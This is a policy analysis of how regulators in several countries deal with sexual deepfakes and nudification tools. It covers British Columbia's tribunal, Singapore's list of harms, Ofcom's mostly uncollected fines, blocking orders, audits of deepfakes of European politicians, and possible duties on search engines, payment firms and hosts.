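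New Zealand's system serves the teacher best. The false-allegation principle fits the racist video, the judge does not have to find that the pupil intended harm, and Netsafe can talk to a child's family before anyone goes to court. An order to publish a correction may help a teacher more than deletion, because colleagues and parents have already seen the video. The woman whose voice was cloned will have the most direct remedy in Singapore, if the government brings the impersonation rule into force. Elsewhere she would have to fit her complaint into a category written for something else, because the stranger may have been friendly to everyone he deceived.

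### Censorship, foreign platforms and staffing

Critics of these bodies object that officials can order speech removed from the internet before a judge has reviewed it. An Australian case supports them. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove a post in which a Canadian activist, Chris Elston, insulted an Australian transgender man. In July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal set the notice aside because it was not satisfied that Elston had intended to cause serious harm. The appeal succeeded, but it took more than a year, and X had blocked the post in Australia in the meantime.

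The risk of political misuse is much lower for sexual deepfakes. An official has to decide whether a picture is intimate and whether the person shown agreed to it, and neither question depends on anyone's political views. False allegations are harder to judge because the official must decide what is true. Singapore's list of harms includes false material and statements that damage a reputation, so a politician could try to use it against a critic. New Zealand leaves compulsory orders to judges, who must consider free speech, but this is slower. A country could sensibly combine the two models by letting officials issue fast orders for intimate images and leaving everything else to judges.

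Complaints bodies can also struggle to get foreign platforms to remove content worldwide. In the dispute over TR's picture, Regehr accepted that ordering X to delete it everywhere could intrude on other countries' authority over their own internet. Australia's commissioner faced the same problem in 2024, when X blocked a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church only for Australian users. A Federal Court judge refused to extend a temporary order to hide the video worldwide, and the commissioner dropped the case. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said she was "deeply disturbed" by X's challenge (B.C. government, 2025).

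A national block still has some value for private victims. The people whose opinion matters most to the colleague probably live in the same country, although they can get around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. A platform's own rules may achieve more than a tribunal order. Regehr found that X deleted some posts containing TR's picture because they broke its terms of service, and such deletions apply worldwide. Platforms sometimes respond to pressure from regulators too. After South Korea's regulator contacted Telegram about sexual deepfakes in September 2024, the app removed 25 videos and apologised, despite its reputation for ignoring governments.

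Officials can ask internet providers to block sites that ignore every request. Australia's new power over nudification services and the Korean and Singaporean blocking systems all depend on this. Blocking makes a site harder for casual visitors to find, but determined users can still reach it.

Each complaint needs a person to look at it, so limited staff affect all of these bodies. The British Columbia tribunal had 8,044 open disputes of all kinds in March 2025, 30% more than a year earlier, and blamed tight budgets. It puts intimate image claims first, so people with other disputes wait longer. Singapore is limiting demand by adding the harms people can complain about in stages. Demand is also likely to grow. AAP's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that Australia's commissioner called for better protection before giving evidence to a federal inquiry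 on AI. Informal requests to platforms help a small office handle more cases, but they leave less of a record for anyone who wants to challenge a removal.

### What other countries could copy

A country whose regulators deal only with companies could start with a support centre like South Korea's. The centre would not need the power to give orders, so it would raise few free-speech problems. It could use rights that victims already have, such as the right to request a takedown under the Take It Down Act or to report content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its staff would find the copies and send the requests, the work that wore TR down.

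The next step would be to give a public body the power to order the removal of a single picture, by the person who posted it as well as the platform. Ofcom or a privacy regulator could do this, but a small tribunal may suit the work better, because a regulator that supervises thousands of companies will always have larger cases. In British Columbia, a body with other duties took on intimate images, so this can be done without building a new institution. Its rule that a victim can apply without naming anyone is worth copying, but the body that makes an order should send it instead of leaving that to the victim, as British Columbia does.

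Singapore's approach to anonymity would also work well in other countries. If an official can obtain an account holder's details, the victim does not need a separate lawsuit to find out whom to sue, and the conditions on using the information give some protection to people who are wrongly accused. Singapore's list of harms is the best model for non-sexual fakes, provided that the government brings those parts of the law into force. Some countries could not copy the list unchanged. In the United States, an official order to remove a non-sexual fake would face a First Amendment challenge, so a judge would probably have to decide first.

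Any new body should also record whether each picture was still online a week and a month after its order. None of the figures above measure that, and it is what a victim most needs to know before choosing where to complain.

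## Why regulators with authority often cannot use it

In British Columbia, TR won an order against X but still had to look for new copies of her picture on her own. Many victims are in a similar position. A law covers what happened and a public body has authority to act, but nobody can identify the person responsible, collect the fine or find every copy.

### Users and operators nobody can name

A regulator needs a name and an address before it can send someone a legal notice. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office can require people to supply information it needs to decide whether an individual used personal data for purely personal purposes. It could therefore ask a social network who runs a fake profile that uses a cloned voice. But the network may hold only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a VPN.

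British police can get messages and account data directly from American companies under an agreement in force since 2022, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The English offence of supplying a nudification tool qualifies, but making or sharing a sexual deepfake does not. For those deepfake offences, police can ask the company to hand over account details voluntarily, but they normally have to go through the American authorities to get the messages, which can take many months.

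Website operators can be just as hard to trace. Mondaq reports that Ofcom fined AVS, an adult-site company, £1 million for lacking robust age checks. The company's Belize address appeared to be the registered address of many companies with no physical offices there, and the BBC asked whether AVS knew about the fine.

### Fines that companies abroad do not pay

Griffiths (2026), who directs Ofcom's online-safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that amount.

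One of the two was First Time Videos, which paid £80,000 and blocked British visitors, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's log of Ofcom's decisions. The other was probably Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, which Ofcom fined the remaining £55,000 in November 2025. Most of the fines in the log concern age checks or unanswered requests for information. Ofcom has only recently begun to investigate services over intimate images, so nobody yet knows how companies will respond to fines over deepfakes.

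If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise Ofcom has to find people and assets abroad and get a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which the UK joined in 2025, excludes administrative matters. It also excludes defamation and privacy, so it does little for a victim who wins a private claim.

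Griffiths points out that Ofcom started with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expects larger firms to pay. But large firms can still cause delay. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for data on how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

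The American message board 4chan has tested Ofcom's reach more than any other service. It had told advertisers that over 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were British, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites research by the group Open Measures that found people taking commissions for deepfakes on a 4chan board that shut in May 2026.

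Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly over age checks. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because American law protects foreign government bodies from most lawsuits (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands breach the First Amendment, a question that would arise if Ofcom asked an American court to enforce the fines.

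In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats evidence from Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, as a defeat for the regulator. He quotes her telling members of parliament that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom may at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money. She was describing a possible outcome, which is a smaller concession than his title suggests, but the results she reported were poor. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reproduces a summary of her evidence by the political website Guido Fawkes, in which four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. Tsai also quotes Byrne on two bills before the US Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, which would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

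### Blocking orders and the changes Ofcom wants

Ofcom can put pressure on a site without collecting a fine. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can ask a court to order firms that supply a site with supporting services, such as payments or advertising, to withdraw them. Under section 146, a court can order internet providers or app stores to block access, but only if the first kind of order has failed to prevent significant harm in the UK or would be unlikely to. Courts can also make interim orders of both kinds.

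A site can avoid these orders by blocking British visitors itself. Linklaters (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ofcom was preparing to seek an order against a suicide forum that it had fined £950,000. The forum then blocked most people in the UK. People could still get in with a VPN, but in July Ofcom decided not to apply for the order, saying the block was the most it could currently achieve under the Act. A site full of sexual deepfakes could avoid an order in the same way.

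Griffiths suggests five changes to the law.

| Rule now | Change Ofcom suggests |
|---|---|
| The site must still be in breach when Ofcom applies | Allow orders in advance against sites that have stopped but could easily return |
| An unpaid fine alone is not a ground for an order | Make it one |
| For an urgent order, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely | Require only grounds to suspect a breach and a risk of serious harm |
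| The Act does not expressly provide for orders that extend to copies of a site | Allow "dynamic" orders that Ofcom can extend without returning to court |
| Only a court can impose these measures | Consider letting Ofcom order a service to act temporarily in urgent cases |

Dynamic orders are the easiest to justify, because a blocked deepfake site can reappear at a new address within hours and English courts already grant similar orders against pirated football streams. Orders over unpaid fines would achieve less than they seem to, because a site that has left the UK has no British customers or income to lose, but they would matter to an operator who hopes to come back.

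The proposal on suspected breaches carries more risk, since a court could cut off a lawful forum before anyone had shown that it did something wrong. Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that even unpopular companies must be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. Ofcom attributes part of its slowness to its duties to consult, gather evidence and hear companies' replies. A temporary order might still have helped during the Grok surge. In late January 2026, Ofcom officials were still describing a "high bar" for asking a court to block X (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). Limiting such orders to switching off one feature for a few weeks, with a quick right of appeal, would avoid most of the danger to lawful speech.

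### Searching for fakes of politicians

Two audits by Agora Digital, a Berlin think tank, show how much material remains easy to find after legislators have acted. In the first, Shultz searched Google for 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries between 16 and 20 July 2026. He limited the searches to 160 sites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women, and sorted the results by type.

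According to *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026), a search found 138 female and nine male legislators depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them, about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, seniority and other factors, the odds for women were 33 times those for men. The search turned up actual fake images or videos in only 38 cases. The others included traces of deleted pages and "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudification tool.

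In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues repeated the exercise between 26 and 30 September for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), this time on 200 sites. They found that 46 women, about one in six of the women MEPs, and four men were affected. Some people appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Live sexualised fake images | 8, all women |
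| Gateway page with a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Live page in the MEP's name, source pictures or a request for fakes | 11 |
| Search record for material that is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| Search record from a site that authorities had removed | 26 |

The first audit also found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically on deepfakes. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement, which may be right, but a search on a few days in July cannot show that the laws have no effect.

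One reason is that the law in a politician's country often does not bind the person who made the fake. An Italian offence may deter Italians, but anyone can fake an Italian politician and post the fake on a site in another country. The audit has no figures from before the laws, so it cannot show whether exposure would have been higher without them. Some parliaments may also have passed laws because their members had already suffered this abuse, which would make the laws look ineffective even if they helped. With 147 affected people spread over 22 countries, a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

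The method also counts some successes as failures, because a site's records can stay in Google after police seize it, and the audits count them as exposure. Yet Shultz notes that the Manhattan district attorney's seizure of eight of the sites shortly before publication ended the exposure of 19 politicians, which is direct evidence that enforcement can work.

The results are even less informative about private victims. A colleague or former partner usually lives under the same law as the woman he targets and has more reason to fear it than an anonymous stranger does. His fake may circulate in a closed chat, which search engines don't cover. So the audits probably undercount abuse and provide little evidence on whether criminal laws deter the people most likely to harm someone they know.

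### Records that outlast the picture

More than a month after US authorities seized CFAKE, the first audit still found 47 search records from the site, and at the end of September the site still appeared in results for ten MEPs. The links no longer led to pictures, but people could still see a politician's name in the title of a fake pornography page.

Shultz's searches covered only a list of suspect sites, so they may have found records that an ordinary search for the person's name would list far down in the results. Even so, a future employer might search more than once. EU privacy law lets a person ask a search engine to remove results about her, but she has to request each web address separately.

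Ofcom's hash-matching measures also cover large general search services, but they cannot detect a leftover line of text in search results because there is no image to match. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically drop every result from a site once authorities have seized it. There is little reason to object, because a court has normally already approved the seizure and the search engine does not have to judge any content. The rule would need a way to restore results if a court later returned the site to its owner.

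### Victims who have to find the images themselves

Privacy complaints, takedown requests and many prosecutions start with a victim who knows that the fake exists. Italy's 2025 deepfake offence normally requires the victim to complain before prosecutors can act. After the first audit, 119 MEPs signed an open letter asking for clear rules and properly staffed authorities to enforce the EU's ban on nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act on their own initiative as well as on complaints.

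Each audit took five days of searching, so a public body could plausibly run the same check every month for people at high risk. The check would work much less well for private people. Shultz tested his method on 100 invented names, and seven matched real adult performers. A nurse who shares a performer's name would get false alarms, and a fake made by her neighbour may not mention her name.

Face-search engines can find pictures of a person without using a name. But a stalker can use the same tool to identify a stranger from a snapshot, and the operator has to build a database of faces to run it. A safer design would let a support centre search on behalf of a victim who has proved her identity and delete her face data afterwards, though it would still miss images in closed chats.

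### Passing a complaint to another regulator

A victim who finds the picture may complain to the wrong body. In the EU, she can go to the privacy regulator in her own country, which passes the case to the regulator where the company has its main European base. That is how Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT could move from Norway to Ireland. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act, the national coordinator assesses a complaint and, where appropriate, sends it to the country where the platform is established, or to another authority at home if the matter belongs there.

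Under these rules, the victim doesn't have to work out who is responsible, but her case joins the queue of a regulator in another country that may have different priorities. A site with no European base has no lead privacy regulator, so each national authority has to deal with it separately. Shultz and colleagues note that such operators are supposed to appoint a representative in the EU, but regulators can rarely enforce this.

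Britain has no general rule requiring one regulator to forward an individual's complaint to another. Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum lets its members share expertise, publish joint guidance and avoid making conflicting demands of the same company. It has no legal powers of its own, and joining it gives members no new authority.

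This kind of cooperation helps when one member can act and another cannot, as with standalone Grok, which the ICO could investigate more fully than Ofcom. It does not help with a man who keeps a sexual deepfake of his colleague on his phone, because he is probably outside the remit of all four members. At most, they could describe the gap to ministers or agree to refer the victim to the police rather than to another regulator.

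Deepfakes of politicians raise the same problem with the Electoral Commission, which is outside the forum. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that the commission has no real remit online and that the Online Safety Act does not cover elections. Inviting the commission to join the forum would improve discussion, but Parliament would still have to decide which body should deal with the fakes.

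### Duties on the firms that sites depend on

An anonymous operator in Belize still depends on search engines, app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars for customers, payments and a web address. Many of these are large companies that regulators can find. Shultz cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another think tank, showing that makers and distributors of sexual deepfakes rely on these mainstream services. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require such firms to check whom they serve, partly through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is preparing.

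Withdrawing a service that a website depends on can shut it down when fines do not. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known deepfake pornography site, closed in May 2025 after a critical service provider permanently withdrew, according to the site's notice. But some sites recover. The forum Kiwi Farms returned with other suppliers after Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped it in 2022.

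| Firm | What a duty might require | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Drop seized sites; stop promoting nudification tools | Hiding news reports and research about the tools |
| App store | Check apps before listing and remove those sold for undressing people | Rejecting ordinary photo editors |
| Payment firm | Refuse merchants that sell fake nudes | Cutting off lawful adult businesses |
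| Host | Remove a tool or image after notice | Deleting whole sites to avoid disputes |
| Domain registrar | Suspend a site's address | Taking down every page, lawful or not |

The strongest case against these duties is that the firms know little about the content and lose almost nothing by refusing a customer. In July 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the games shop itch.io hid its adult games from search, including lawful ones whose developers had no court to appeal to. A payment firm that could be fined for serving a deepfake site would have even more reason to drop customers with any sexual content.

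Rules written with large companies like Google and Visa in mind could also apply to small hosting firms and volunteers who cannot afford to vet customers. Smith cites a government estimate that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the Online Safety Act have fewer than ten employees.

Shultz and colleagues also propose a "failure to prevent" offence like Britain's, under which a large company can be guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to stop this. This would be hard to apply to payment firms, because a nudification site is a customer rather than an employee, and a firm may have millions of customers. Legislators would have to decide how much the firm should know about each of them.

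A duty to act on notice from a court or regulator avoids much of this. A public body would decide that the site is unlawful, the firm would have to withdraw its service by a deadline, and the site could appeal. Section 144 of the Online Safety Act already lets British courts do roughly this for services the Act covers. The Act gives app stores no safety duties of their own, but a court can order them to withdraw an app. An EU authority enforcing the new ban could use the same approach against sellers it cannot find, because their customers still pay by card.

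Operators can switch to cryptocurrency or to hosts that ignore complaints, and Shultz reports that the trade has moved out of public view since the big sites closed. That makes the tools harder to find for a curious teenager, but not for someone determined to hurt a particular person.
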